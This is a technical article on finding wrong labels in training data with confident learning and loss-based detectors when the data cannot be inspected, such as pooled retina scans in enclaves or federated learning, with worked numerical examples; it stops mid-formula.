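# Finding wrong labels with confident learning in data nobody can inspect

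## Wrong labels, automatic flags and data nobody can open

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples that already have an answer, called a label. A program that grades eye scans, for instance, learns from scans that doctors have graded, and it can pick up the doctors' errors along with their skill. Label noise means wrong labels in a dataset, whether accidental or deliberate, and the noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong.

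Software can search for label noise. Confident learning uses a model's predicted probabilities and the given labels to estimate how many labels of each class are wrong and which ones. Loss-based methods pick out the examples that a model fits badly. Both produce flags, each marking one example's label as probably wrong. Normally a person then looks at the flagged examples, but sometimes privacy law, a contract or the design of the computer system keeps the data closed, and the flags have to be used unchecked.

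Suppose five hospitals want to pool their labelled retina scans to train a model for diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes does to the back of the eye. Each hospital's own doctors graded its scans. Each hospital is a contributor, a party that supplies part of the training data.

### How labels go wrong, and what they do to a model

*An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) lists several reasons doctors mislabel eye scans: a lesion may fill only a small part of the image, a tired or less experienced doctor may overlook it, and ophthalmologists disagree over hard cases. Other datasets get their labels from cheaper sources. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) describes hand-written rules that label examples in bulk, crowd workers who follow guidelines inconsistently, and labels taken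 from search engine results. A contributor can also change labels deliberately to damage or steer the model, which is called label flipping.

If the scan determines the grade, any other label is wrong, but often the scan does not determine it. George and colleagues imagine an input that belongs to one class with 99% probability and to another with 1%, and ask whether an example with the unlikely label is mislabelled. They fix a threshold and count a label as wrong when its true probability falls below it, though in practice nobody knows that probability. If half of all specialists would grade a scan as mild and half as moderate, neither label is wrong.

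Early in training, a model learns the patterns that most labels share, but with enough passes over the data it also memorises the exceptions, including clear errors. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers for 40 passes on CIFAR-10N, a public set of small photographs. The classifiers ended up reproducing 99–100% of the wrong labels that human annotators had left in the set.

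Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, measured how label errors affect accuracy on PathMNIST, a public set of bowel tissue images in nine classes. With random label errors at a rate of 20%, ordinary training peaked at 94.4% accuracy on the test images and finished at 84.0%. At a rate of 50%, it still peaked at 93.8% but finished at only 52.3%. Choosing the model from the moment of highest accuracy on a validation set that was also noisy gave 93.0%, so the noisy labels were good enough to show when to stop training. Random errors were easier to handle than errors that depended on the image. When Ma and colleagues gave images wrong labels mostly from classes that a model rates as likely for them, the peak at 50% noise was only 76.6%.

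### What the reviewer is for

One remedy is to grade everything twice. For DRTiD, a public retinopathy dataset that Ma and colleagues use, community health workers labelled 3,100 images and experts then agreed on a reference grade for each. That takes a lot of expert time, which detectors are meant to save. A detector scores each example and ranks the most doubtful labels first. A specialist then checks the scans at the top of the list and corrects any wrong labels.

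Suppose the hospitals have pooled 1,000 scans, 100 of them mislabeled, and the detector flags 90. The counts below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any detector.

| | Label wrong | Label right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 28 | 882 | 910 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged examples whose labels are wrong, here 72 of 90, or 80%. Recall is the share of wrong labels that the detector flags, here 72 of 100, or 72%.

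AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random right one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. Calculating it normally requires the full list of scores, but the table allows a rough version that uses only whether each label was flagged and counts ties as half. The detector flags a random wrong label with probability 0.72 and leaves a random right one unflagged with probability 0.98. The rough AUC is the average of these two probabilities, 0.85.

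The noise rate affects these measures differently. If the doctors are more careful and only 10 labels in 1,000 are wrong, the same detector catches about 7 of the 10 and also flags 2% of the 990 correct ones, about 20 scans. Precision drops from 80% to about 27%, while recall and AUC stay the same. Nobody can calculate precision from a published AUC without knowing the noise rate.

The specialist who opens the 90 flagged scans repairs 72 labels and learns from that count that the precision is 80%. To estimate the recall, she would also have to check a random sample of the 910 unflagged scans. Only an experimenter who changed the labels on purpose knows the whole table from the start.

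Human reviewers make errors too. *Assessing Impact of Data Quality in Early Post-Operative Glioblastoma Segmentation* examined outlines that doctors drew around brain tumours after surgery. It found that model performance fell as the quality of the outlines fell, but also that raters agreed poorly on that quality. If one reviewer measures the precision of automatic flags, the result therefore depends partly on that reviewer's judgement.

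Still, without review nobody does either job. The checker, meaning the party or program that runs the detector and acts on its flags, has to replace the specialist with a fixed rule. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) describes a label audit as a representation of the data, a statistic computed on it, and a rule that turns the scores into deletions, none of which uses a true label. Applied to the table, such a rule deletes 72 bad scans and 18 good ones and keeps 28 bad ones, and nobody knows any of the three numbers. The 18 good scans may not be a random sample. George and colleagues point out that where data are scarce, a rare but correct example looks much like an error, and that rare examples carry most of the information about small groups of people. If one of the five hospitals treats an unusual population, the deleted good scans may come mainly from there.

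### Pooled data in an enclave

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Its protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026).

*Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) describes the arrangement for cases like the five hospitals. Hospitals hold patient data but may have little expertise in machine learning, while a company has a model but too little data. Each party encrypts its data or model, uploads it to a cloud it does not trust, and releases the key only after remote attestation. This is a signed report, rooted in the hardware, that lets an outsider check that the enclave is genuine and contains the expected program, identified by a measurement such as a hash.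 The report proves which code ran, but not whether the labels are true.

Inside the enclave, a detector can do everything it could do on open data. It has the scans and labels of all five hospitals and can compare one hospital's grades with a model that learned from the other four. However, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that most widely available enclaves run on the central processor and are often impractical for full-scale training. This can be an obstacle for confident learning, which usually needs several trainings, though the design of Chen and colleagues also supports enclaves with graphics processors. The main limitation is that the specialist cannot look at the scans, since the hospitals agreed to pool them on the condition that no outsider would open them.

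Chen and colleagues assume that no party trusts another. The cloud operator may tamper with the operating system, the company may write training code that leaks patient data, and some hospitals may collude with the company against the rest. They leave attacks on the hardware out of scope. Most of these threats concern secrecy, which a hospital does not breach by loading wrong labels. Citing earlier work, they argue that code in an enclave can check how trustworthy and useful a dataset is without exposing it. For labels, such a check can use little beyond the kind of detector described above.

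A hospital can also commit to its data in advance by sending the others a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, so that they can detect a later swap. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025) notes that this technique cannot fully prevent dishonest behaviour, for instance when a party later claims to have lost the original. The fingerprint also does not help with labels that were already wrong when the hospital sent it.

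### Federated learning

In federated learning, the data stay with their owners, so no single place holds all the labels. When the owners are hospitals, for example, a server sends the current model to every hospital, each hospital trains it on its own scans and labels and returns the changed weights, and the server averages the weights and starts another round.

Federated learning gives a detector less information than an enclave does. Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues (2026) note in *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* that many methods depend on signals from pooled data that hospitals in a federation do not have, such as loss statistics over the whole set, the average example of each class or a clean validation set. When the hospitals' models are averaged, one hospital's wrong labels can also harm the model for hospitals whose labels are clean.

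Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024) trained models on lung scans at six German university hospitals without being able to inspect the data. In *Real-World Federated Learning in Radiology*, they report that they noticed some inconsistencies in the annotations only because the model did noticeably worse at particular sites. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger brain tumour project, in which low local scores revealed wrong reference labels at one site and subtler errors surfaced only after training had ended. A low score is weak evidence of wrong labels, though, because older scanners or sicker patients can also lower a site's score.

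Tölle, Garthe and colleagues (2025), in *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, found a partial solution to this problem in heart scans from eight German hospitals. They compared the relative positions of anatomical landmarks across sites, which revealed swapped landmark labels without disclosing patient information. This worked because anatomy roughly fixes where the landmarks lie, so the same check can't be applied to a retinopathy grade, which has no position to compare.

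Both the server and the hospitals can cheat. Chen and colleagues point to work in which a malicious server infers private data from the updates. A hospital can train on flipped labels or send a tampered update. One defence would be to test every update on a shared set of trusted scans, but *PoCQ* (2026) observes that a hospital federation can hardly assemble such a set when the records cannot leave the hospitals. The paper also describes attackers who know the defence and shape their updates to stay within the range it accepts.

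### An audit from statistics alone

Here the auditor receives only some numbers about each example, not the data or a model update. Li and colleagues propose this for sensitive records whose labels a buyer or a regulator wants to check. The owner runs a trained model on its own examples and computes 2K + 4 numbers for each, where K is the number of classes, so an image dataset with ten classes needs 24 numbers per image. The auditor applies a fixed rule to these numbers and gets the same flags as somebody with full access would. The images and the model's internal response to them stay with the owner.

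The weak point here is that the owner calculates the 24 numbers. Nothing in them shows that they come from the real scans, the real labels or the agreed program, so an owner who wants a good report can supply numbers that produce one. Running the calculation in an enclave would show which program produced the numbers, but not whether the owner gave it the real records. The auditor could also cheat by trying to rebuild the images, an attack Li and colleagues tested on their own scheme. They leave auditing many owners at once, which five hospitals would need, to future work.

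### Which, how many and whose

In all these settings, the checker needs to know which labels are wrong. Precision, recall and AUC measure how well a detector identifies individual wrong labels.

A detector that is poor at finding individual wrong labels can sometimes still give a good estimate of how many there are. Li and colleagues state that the share of examples a detector flags equals the noise rate times recall divided by precision. In the table above, that is 10% × 0.72 / 0.80, or 9%, slightly below the true rate of 10%. A worse detector that flagged 100 scans, 50 of them wrongly, would have a precision and a recall of 50%, and its estimate would be exactly 10%. A hospital could rely on that total, but deleting the flagged scans could still do harm because half of them are correctly labeled.

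An overall noise rate doesn't show which contributors supplied the wrong labels. A rate of 10% over 1,000 scans from five equal hospitals could mean 10% at each, or 2% at four of them and 42% at the fifth. One test is to remove each hospital's data in turn and retrain, which requires a full training run per hospital. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* states that this cannot detect a backdoor, meaning planted examples that let an attacker control what the model does. Even when the test does single out the fifth hospital, it doesn't show whether the cause is a badly trained grader or a deliberate attack. This matters because an attacker can choose which labels to change so that the detector misses them, while a grader's mistakes don't depend on which detector is used.

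## How confident learning and loss-based detectors flag a label

George and colleagues describe most detectors as a score, which ranks the examples, and a threshold, which sets how many are flagged. A reviewer can use the ranking alone and stop when most of the labels look right, but a checker who cannot look at the data also depends on the threshold.

Confident learning calculates its thresholds from the data. In *Confident Learning* (2019), Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang combined older ideas about counting, pruning and ranking into the method, which they released as a software package called cleanlab. Loss-based detectors track how hard each label is for a model to learn. Most of them appeared between 2018 and 2022, and researchers still use the originals. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) uses confident learning and a loss-based method called area under the margin, and *An assessment of data-centric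 methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (2026) applies both to remote-sensing data.

### Predictions for unseen examples

Confident learning uses each example's existing label and a model's predicted probability of every class for that example. The probabilities must be out-of-sample, meaning the model did not train on that example. Otherwise, the model may have memorised a wrong label and will repeat it.

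Northcutt and colleagues obtain these probabilities by four-fold cross-validation. They split the data into four parts, train a model on three and use it to predict the fourth, and repeat this until they have predictions for every part. Any classifier that outputs probabilities will work. They used neural networks for photographs and logistic regression, a much simpler model, for product reviews.

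Cross-validation keeps an example's own label out of the model's training data, but not the labels of similar examples. Suppose one of the five hospitals always grades mild cases as moderate. If the split is random, about three quarters of that hospital's scans are in each training set, so the model may learn to predict the same wrong labels. The checker could instead make each hospital its own part and predict its labels with a model trained on the other four. But that model's training data would include none of the held-out hospital's cameras or patients, so its predictions could differ from correct labels.

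### A threshold for each class

An example's self-confidence is the probability that the model gives to the label the example already carries. The threshold for a class j is the average self-confidence of the n(j) examples labelled j:

t(j) = (sum of p(j) over the examples labelled j) / n(j)

Take ten scans with two possible grades, A and B. The probabilities below are invented.

| Scan | Given label | p(A) | p(B) | Counted as |
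|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.95 | 0.05 | A |
| 2 | A | 0.90 | 0.10 | A |
| 3 | A | 0.85 | 0.15 | A |
| 4 | A | 0.80 | 0.20 | A |
| 5 | A | 0.75 | 0.25 | A |
| 6 | A | 0.10 | 0.90 | B |
| 7 | B | 0.10 | 0.90 | B |
| 8 | B | 0.20 | 0.80 | B |
| 9 | B | 0.40 | 0.60 | not counted |
| 10 | B | 0.80 | 0.20 | A |

The six self-confidences for label A add up to 4.35, so t(A) = 4.35 / 6 = 0.725. The four for label B add up to 2.5, so t(B) = 2.5 / 4 = 0.625.

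A scan counts as a likely A if its p(A) is at least 0.725, and as a likely B if its p(B) is at least 0.625. Scan 6 is labeled A, but its p(B) is 0.90, so it counts as a likely B. Scan 10 counts as a likely A because its p(A) is 0.80, although it is labeled B. Scan 9 reaches neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the count.

A separate threshold for each class corrects for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. If the model generally gives A high probabilities, t(A) rises and a scan needs a higher p(A) to count as an A. Assigning every scan to its most probable class would put too many scans in the class the model overrates.

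Wrong labels also move the thresholds. Without scan 6, t(A) would be 4.25 / 5 = 0.85, and scans 4 and 5 would no longer reach it. If two more scans like scan 6 were added with label A, t(A) would fall to about 0.57. Even if the model's probabilities stayed the same, the method would then flag a scan labelled B with a p(A) of 0.60, which it would not have flagged before. One contributor's wrong labels can therefore change which of the other contributors' scans the method flags.

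### The confident joint

Confident learning records these counts in a table called the confident joint. Cell C(i, j) holds the number of examples labeled i that count as likely members of class j.

| | Likely A | Likely B | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Labelled B | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The method accepts the labels in the diagonal cells and flags the two examples off the diagonal, scans 6 and 10.

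With more classes, an example can reach several thresholds at once, which Northcutt and colleagues call a collision. They assign the example to the class with the highest probability among those whose thresholds it reaches. If the thresholds for three grades are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.50 and a scan has probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, it reaches the first two and counts as the first grade. Collisions happen mostly when a model spreads its probabilities evenly. They cannot happen in the ten-scan example, because each scan's two probabilities add up to 1 and the two thresholds add up to 1.35.

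An example with nearly equal probabilities for every class usually reaches no threshold. Northcutt and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the method ignores pure noise and images that belong to none of the classes. The counts depend on whether a probability reaches its threshold, not on its exact value. Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the model's errors, the counting finds all the wrong labels and no others.

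A large off-diagonal cell can also point to a badly defined class. In ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, Northcutt and colleagues found 645 images labelled "projectile" that counted as "missile", and 539 labelled "tub" that counted as "bathtub". A missile is a kind of projectile, so the class list is at fault. Anyone who knows the class names can see this from the table without opening an image. With retinopathy grades, the cause is harder to identify. If many scans labelled mild count as moderate, the table would look the same whether graders were careless or hospitals drew the boundary in different places.

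### From the counts to a noise rate

The confident joint leaves some examples out, so its rows may not add up to the number of examples that carry each label. Northcutt and colleagues correct this by stretching each row to its full size and dividing by the total number of examples, n:

Q(i, j) = C(i, j) / (sum of row i) × n(i) / n

No row can be empty, because in every class at least one example has a self-confidence equal to or above the average.

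In the example, row A contains all six scans labelled A, so its entries become 5/10 = 0.50 and 1/10 = 0.10. Row B contains only three of the four scans labelled B, so each count grows by a third, to 1.33 and 2.67. Dividing by ten gives 0.133 and 0.267.

| | Truly A | Truly B | Given share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| Labelled B | 0.133 | 0.267 | 0.400 |
| Estimated true share | 0.633 | 0.367 | 1.000 |

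The estimated noise rate is the sum of the off-diagonal cells, 0.100 + 0.133 = 0.233, or 23.3%. The method flags only 20% of the scans. The difference comes from scan 9, which was not counted. The correction assumes that uncounted examples are mislabelled as often as counted examples with the same label. One of the three counted scans labelled B looks wrong, so the correction adds a third of a wrong label for scan 9. If the uncounted examples are mostly difficult scans that the doctors graded correctly, the estimate is too high.

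The same table gives the mislabeling rate in each direction. An estimated 21% of true A scans carry label B (0.133 / 0.633), and an estimated 27% of true B scans carry label A (0.100 / 0.367).

### Five rules for removal

Northcutt and colleagues compare five ways to choose which examples to remove.

1. Flag every example whose most probable class differs from its label. This baseline uses no class thresholds.
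2. Flag every example that the confident joint counts off the diagonal. This is their default.
3. Prune by class. For each label, take the estimated number of wrong labels from the table of Q and remove that many examples, starting with the lowest self-confidence.
4. Prune by noise rate. For each off-diagonal cell, remove the estimated number of examples, starting with those for which the probability of the other class exceeds the probability of the given label by the most.
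5. Remove only the examples that both kinds of pruning would remove.

All five rules select scans 6 and 10 from the ten scans, if we round the estimate of 1.33 wrong labels among the scans labelled B down to one. The rules differ on less clear cases. The first rule would flag a scan labelled A with a p(B) of 0.55, but the second would not, because 0.55 is below the threshold for B.

Pruning by class and pruning by noise rate can remove examples in a different order when there are three or more classes. Suppose two scans carry the same label. For the first, the model gives that label 20% and two other grades 40% each. For the second, it gives the label 30% and one other grade 70%. Pruning by class removes the first scan sooner because its self-confidence is lower. Pruning by noise rate removes the second sooner because another grade exceeds the label by 40 points, compared with 20 for the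 first.

The choice of rule can affect many examples. Northcutt and colleagues ran all five rules on one million Amazon reviews, a set in which they had included many reviews with suspect ratings. The second rule removed about 246,000 reviews and the first about 291,000. A person who can read the reviews could sample the 45,000 or so that make up the difference and see which rule is more accurate. Someone checking a sealed dataset can't do this and has to pick a rule beforehand.

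Removing examples changes the class balance, so Northcutt and colleagues weight the remaining examples in the final training. The weight of a class is its estimated true share divided by its diagonal entry in Q. For A the weight is 0.633 / 0.500 = 1.27, so the five remaining A scans count as 6.3, which matches the estimated number of true A scans. For B the weight is 0.367 / 0.267 = 1.38, so the three remaining B scans count as 4.1, somewhat more than the estimate of 3.7, because scan 9 stayed in the data.

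The counting takes very little time. On CIFAR-10, the ten-class photograph set that CIFAR-10N is based on, Northcutt and colleagues needed about an hour for cross-validation, less than a minute to find the errors and another hour to retrain.

### Why wrong labels are harder to learn

The loss measures how badly a model's prediction fits a label. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the self-confidence. Scan 1, with a self-confidence of 0.95, has a loss of 0.05, and Scan 6, with 0.10, has a loss of 2.30. Sorting examples from highest to lowest loss is therefore the same as sorting them from lowest to highest self-confidence, except that loss-based detectors usually take the loss from a model that is training on those examples.

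The loss can reveal a wrong label because the model also learns from similar examples with correct labels. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, give the example of a bird labelled as a dog. Training on this image pushes the model's prediction for it towards "dog", while training on the correctly labelled birds pushes that prediction towards "bird". Early in training, the correctly labelled birds have the larger combined effect, so the mislabelled image has a high loss. The loss on a correctly labelled bird falls quickly because training on the other birds also pushes its prediction towards "bird".

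This difference fades as the model memorises the wrong labels. Li and colleagues saved copies of their image classifiers during training. After two passes over the data, the losses of the wrong labels were clearly separated from those of the right ones, but after forty passes the two groups overlapped heavily. A checker who receives only the finished model therefore misses most of this signal, while one who controls the training can record the losses as they change.

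A model doesn't always learn correct labels before wrong ones. Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021), in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, point out that a rare, correctly labelled example can be harder to memorise than a common kind of error. If one hospital makes the same mistake on hundreds of similar scans, the model may learn that mistake early, while a correctly graded scan of an unusual eye keeps a high loss.

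### Small-loss selection and mixtures

Small-loss selection treats the examples with the smallest losses as correct and the rest as suspect. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, give Co-teaching, a 2018 training method, as the classic example. It trains two networks at once. In each small batch, each network picks the low-loss examples, and the other network trains only on those. Because each network selects the other's training examples, a wrong label that one network has begun to memorise doesn't automatically stay in its own training set.

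To apply the rule, the checker must choose how many examples to drop. In the ten-scan example, the three largest losses are 2.30 for scan 6, 1.61 for scan 10 and 0.51 for scan 9. If the checker assumes that 10% of the labels are wrong, the rule flags only scan 6. At 20% it also flags scan 10, and at 30% it flags scan 9 as well. When Northcutt and colleagues used Co-teaching for their final training step, they set the dropped share to half the noise rate, which they knew because they had planted the errors.

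A mixture model estimates the number from the losses themselves. Its premise is that the losses form two overlapping humps, a low one for right labels and a high one for wrong labels. A fitting procedure finds the position, width and size of each hump. For an example with loss L, the probability that its label is wrong is then

π × h(L) / (π × h(L) + (1 − π) × l(L))

where h and l are the heights of the high-loss and low-loss curves at L and π is the share of examples in the high-loss hump. Suppose that h is 0.4 and l is 0.01 at a loss of 2. If 10% of the examples are in the high-loss hump, the probability is 0.04 / 0.049, or 82%. If only 1% are, it is 0.004 / 0.0139, or 29%. The same loss can thus lead to a flag in a dataset with many errors and to none in a cleaner one.

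Pickler and colleagues describe DivideMix, which fits a mixture of two bell curves to the losses after every pass over the data, and Wrong Event, which fits the mixture to counts of how often the model's prediction missed the label during training. Pleiss and colleagues compared their own method with two that fit mixtures to the losses, one using bell curves and the other using beta curves, which can be lopsided.

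The mixture model doesn't need an estimate of the noise rate, but it always fits two components to the losses, even when every label is correct. The high-loss component then consists of difficult examples, and a reviewer who opened a few would see that their labels were right.

### Area under the margin

A single loss depends on when the checker records it. Pleiss and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over the whole training run. Their measure uses the model's raw scores for each class, from which it calculates its probabilities. At each pass t, the margin is

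M(t) = score of the given label − highest score of any other class

and the area under the margin, or AUM, is the average of M(t) over all passes. Suppose that a wrongly labelled scan has margins of −4, −2, 0 and +2 over four passes and a correctly labelled one has +1, +3, +4 and +4. At the last pass the model predicts the given label in both cases. The averages are −1 and +3, so the early disagreement still shows.

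Zero is a poor threshold for AUM because the right threshold depends on the dataset. With 40% planted errors, AUM values on CIFAR-10 ran from about −4 to 2, and most of the negative ones belonged to wrongly labelled images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they ran from about −7 to 5, and up to 40% of the correctly labelled images were below zero.

Pleiss and colleagues set the AUM threshold by moving a random sample of the training examples to a new class that does not really exist. They use a new class because a random label from the existing ones could accidentally correct a wrong label. With 1,000 scans in five grades, the sample would be 1,000 / 6, or about 167 scans. Every label in the fake class is wrong, so the model can learn these labels only by memorising them. The threshold is the AUM value that 99% of the relabelled examples fall below, and the method flags any other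 example at or below it.

The first training run does not check the scans placed in the fake class, so a second run with a different planted set checks them. Both runs stop about halfway through normal training, before the model has memorised much, so together they take about as much compute as one full training run.

None of these steps requires a person, so the method suits sealed data well. However, the planted labels resemble gross errors, so the method may miss subtler ones. For example, if a mild case is graded as moderate, the many moderate scans that look similar may raise its AUM above that of the planted labels.

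Pickler and colleagues vary this idea by averaging the model's probabilities over all passes before calculating the margin from the logarithms of those averages. After testing many combinations, they recommend this one when the checker knows nothing about the kind of noise.

### Forgetting times

A model can get an example right at one point in training and wrong later. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, call this a forgetting event. Each time an example comes up for training, they check whether the model predicts its label, and they add one to the example's count if it did last time but doesn't now. They then rank examples by this count, treating those the model never learns as having an infinite count.

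In one test, they changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random. The model forgot every example with a changed label at least once, and the examples it forgot most often were ones with changed labels. An example that the model learns and never forgets therefore probably has a correct label. But a forgotten example isn't necessarily mislabeled, since even with the original labels, only 31.3% of the CIFAR-10 images remained unforgotten in all five training runs. Many of the images that the model forgot most often looked unusual, such as a truck against a brown background.

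*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) adds a second training stage to separate rare examples from mislabelled ones. It trains a model on one part of the data, then on another. For each example in the first part, it records the pass after which the model never again predicts the given label. The model tends to forget mislabelled examples early, because nothing in the second part supports their labels. The first stage alone, which measures how long the model takes to learn an example, distinguished poorly between rare and complex examples. Scoring the whole dataset requires swapping the two parts and training again.

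Both measures rank examples but don't set a threshold. A reviewer would look at examples forgotten ten times, then those forgotten five times, and stop where the labels begin to look right.

### Neighbours in a feature space

SimiFeat, the method of Zhu and colleagues, trains no model on the suspect labels. A model trained elsewhere converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, which are similar for similar images. For each image, the method finds the ten nearest neighbours and flags the image if its label differs from the most common label among them. It repeats this 21 times with slightly altered versions of the images and keeps flags that appear in more than half of the rounds. A second variant ranks the images of each class by how well their labels match their neighbourhoods. It then flags as many as a separate estimator, using only the features and the given labels, estimates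 to be wrong. The method's accuracy depends on the features. With CLIP, a general model trained on images and text, an image and its neighbours all belonged to the same true class for 64% of CIFAR-10 images but only 20% of CIFAR-100 images. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026), which applies both variants to object detection, also notes that the method is sensitive to the choice of feature model and distance measure.

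Some newer detectors combine these approaches. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*, Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023) keep the CLIP features fixed, train only a logistic regression on them and apply confident learning to its probabilities. In *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels*, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first accept the examples whose labels match those of their neighbours. They train a classifier on this set, add the remaining examples whose labels it confirms, and retrain it. Examples still outside the set at the end are suspect.

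### What each detector needs

The table lists what a checker needs for each method and the setting a reviewer would normally adjust after looking at some flagged examples.

| Detector | Training runs | Records from training | Outside model | Noise rate | Setting a reviewer would adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | Four, with four-fold cross-validation | None | None | Estimated from the counts | Removal rule; class threshold |
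| Small-loss selection | One, or two networks side by side | Losses early in training | None | Must be guessed | Share of examples to flag |
| Mixture on losses | One, or two networks side by side | Losses at a chosen pass | None | Estimated from the humps | Probability needed for a flag; choice of pass |
| Area under the margin | Two half-length runs | Class scores at every pass | None | Not needed | Percentile of the planted examples |
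| Forgetting events | One | Right or wrong at each presentation | None | Not needed for the ranking | Number of events needed for a flag |
| Second-split forgetting | Two stages, repeated to cover all data | Predictions at every pass of the second stage | None | Not needed for the ranking | Pass that counts as early |
| SimiFeat | None | None | Feature model | Estimated in the ranking variant | Number of neighbours; choice of feature model |

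The computing time for training matters most in an enclave without a graphics processor. Srikanth and colleagues timed several detectors on one graphics processor. Confident learning with ten rounds of cross-validation and full training took 40 hours. SimiFeat and their own method, which combines fixed features, logistic regression and confident learning, each took 2 hours. They chose logistic regression partly to depend less on graphics processors, which would also help a checker whose enclave has none.

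The fixed features have to come from an outside model, though. Pickler and colleagues excluded methods that use outside models from their benchmark, partly because such models may not exist in very specialised fields. Retina scans look little like the ordinary photographs in CIFAR-10, and a feature model that places scans from the same camera close together could put one hospital's mislabelled scans next to each other.

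A checker that controls the training program, as it would in an enclave, can easily collect records from training, but these are usually missing when somebody hands over a finished model. TracIn, which estimates how much an example's own training updates reduced its loss, needs copies of the model from several points in training, but the label-swap audit of Li and colleagues needs only the final model.

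A method that only ranks examples can sometimes take its threshold from another method. TracIn is one such method, and Srikanth and colleagues found its results sensitive to where the list is cut. They used thresholds from confident learning, which improved TracIn substantially. The same could be done with forgetting counts, but this would need the extra training runs that confident learning requires.

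Even methods that calculate their own threshold leave some choices to the user. Northcutt and colleagues use the average self-confidence as the class threshold, but note that the 90th percentile would find errors with higher confidence. On ImageNet, they retrained with 20%, 40% and up to 100% of the flagged images removed, and compared accuracy on a separate validation set. The user also has to choose the underlying model's learning rate and training length, which matter because a poor model gives poor scores. Pickler and colleagues tuned these on validation data with the same kind of noise, because a clean validation set would itself need manual labelling. For the detectors' own settings, they mostly kept the defaults, and briefly tried using a small set of examples with both noisy and corrected labels. Someone checking data they can't inspect wouldn't have such a set.

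They also made every detector flag a share of the examples equal to the true noise rate. This is fair for a comparison, and it makes precision and recall equal, because the number of flags equals the number of wrong labels. Someone checking sealed data has to estimate or guess that rate. If 100 of the 1,000 pooled scans have wrong labels and the checker assumes 200, precision cannot exceed 50%, however good the ranking is. If the checker assumes 50, recall cannot exceed 50%.

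## What theory guarantees, and what it cannot tell from labels alone

Northcutt and colleagues prove two theorems about when confident learning flags every wrong label and no correct ones, which means 100% precision and recall. Nobody would then need to look at the flagged scans. If the data can't be inspected, this guarantee is useful only if its conditions hold and there is some way to check that they do.

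### The noise matrix

Both theorems assume class-conditional noise, where the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Under this assumption, doctors may confuse mild disease with moderate more often than with severe, but every mild scan has the same chance of each error. A table called the noise transition matrix then gives all the error rates. Its entry T(i, j) is the chance that an example of true class j is labeled i.

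As an invented example, suppose the pooled data contain 500 truly mild and 500 truly moderate scans, and the graders tend to overrate mild disease.

| | Truly mild | Truly moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled mild | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Labelled moderate | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Of the mild scans, 275 carry the wrong label, and so do 50 of the moderate ones. The noise rate is 32.5%.

### When the flags are exact

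The theorem for ideal probabilities requires a model that predicts, for every example x of true class j,

p(i; x) = T(i, j)

Such a model predicts the label a scan will carry, including the graders' errors. It gives every truly mild scan a probability of 0.45 for mild and 0.55 for moderate, and every truly moderate scan 0.10 for mild and 0.90 for moderate.

Of the 275 scans labelled mild, 225 have a self-confidence of 0.45 and 50 have 0.10. The threshold for mild is the average of these values, 0.386. The same calculation for the 725 scans labelled moderate gives 0.767. A truly mild scan reaches the threshold for mild and misses the one for moderate, and a truly moderate scan does the opposite, so the method flags exactly the 325 wrong labels. A rule that assigned each scan to its most probable class would classify all 1,000 scans as moderate and flag the 275 labelled mild, only 50 of which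 are mislabelled.

This works because of the rows of the matrix. With ideal probabilities, the threshold for label i is

t(i) = sum over j of T(i, j) × P(true class j, given label i)

which is a weighted average of row i. If the diagonal entry T(i, i) is the largest in its row, the average cannot exceed it, so every example that truly belongs to class i reaches the threshold for i. In the example, this means that truly mild scans must carry the label "mild" more often than truly moderate scans do, and 0.45 is indeed larger than 0.10. The graders may still mislabel most of the mild scans.

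The ideal theorem also requires each diagonal entry to be the largest in its column, meaning that the correct label is the most common one for each true class. The proof uses this condition only to settle collisions, when an example reaches the thresholds of several classes. The retinopathy case breaks the column condition (0.45 is less than 0.55) but has no collisions, and Northcutt and colleagues show that the row condition is then enough. They also show that the result still holds if the model scales or shifts all its probabilities for a class by the same amount, because the threshold changes in the same way.

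### How much prediction error the theorem tolerates

The theorem for noisy probabilities allows a different error for every example and class. Let e(x, j) be the predicted minus the ideal probability of class j for example x, let m(j) be the average of this error over all examples, and let k be the true class of x. The flags are exact if there are no collisions, each diagonal entry is the largest in its row, and, for every example and class,

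|e(x, j) − m(j)| < |T(j, k) − t(j)|

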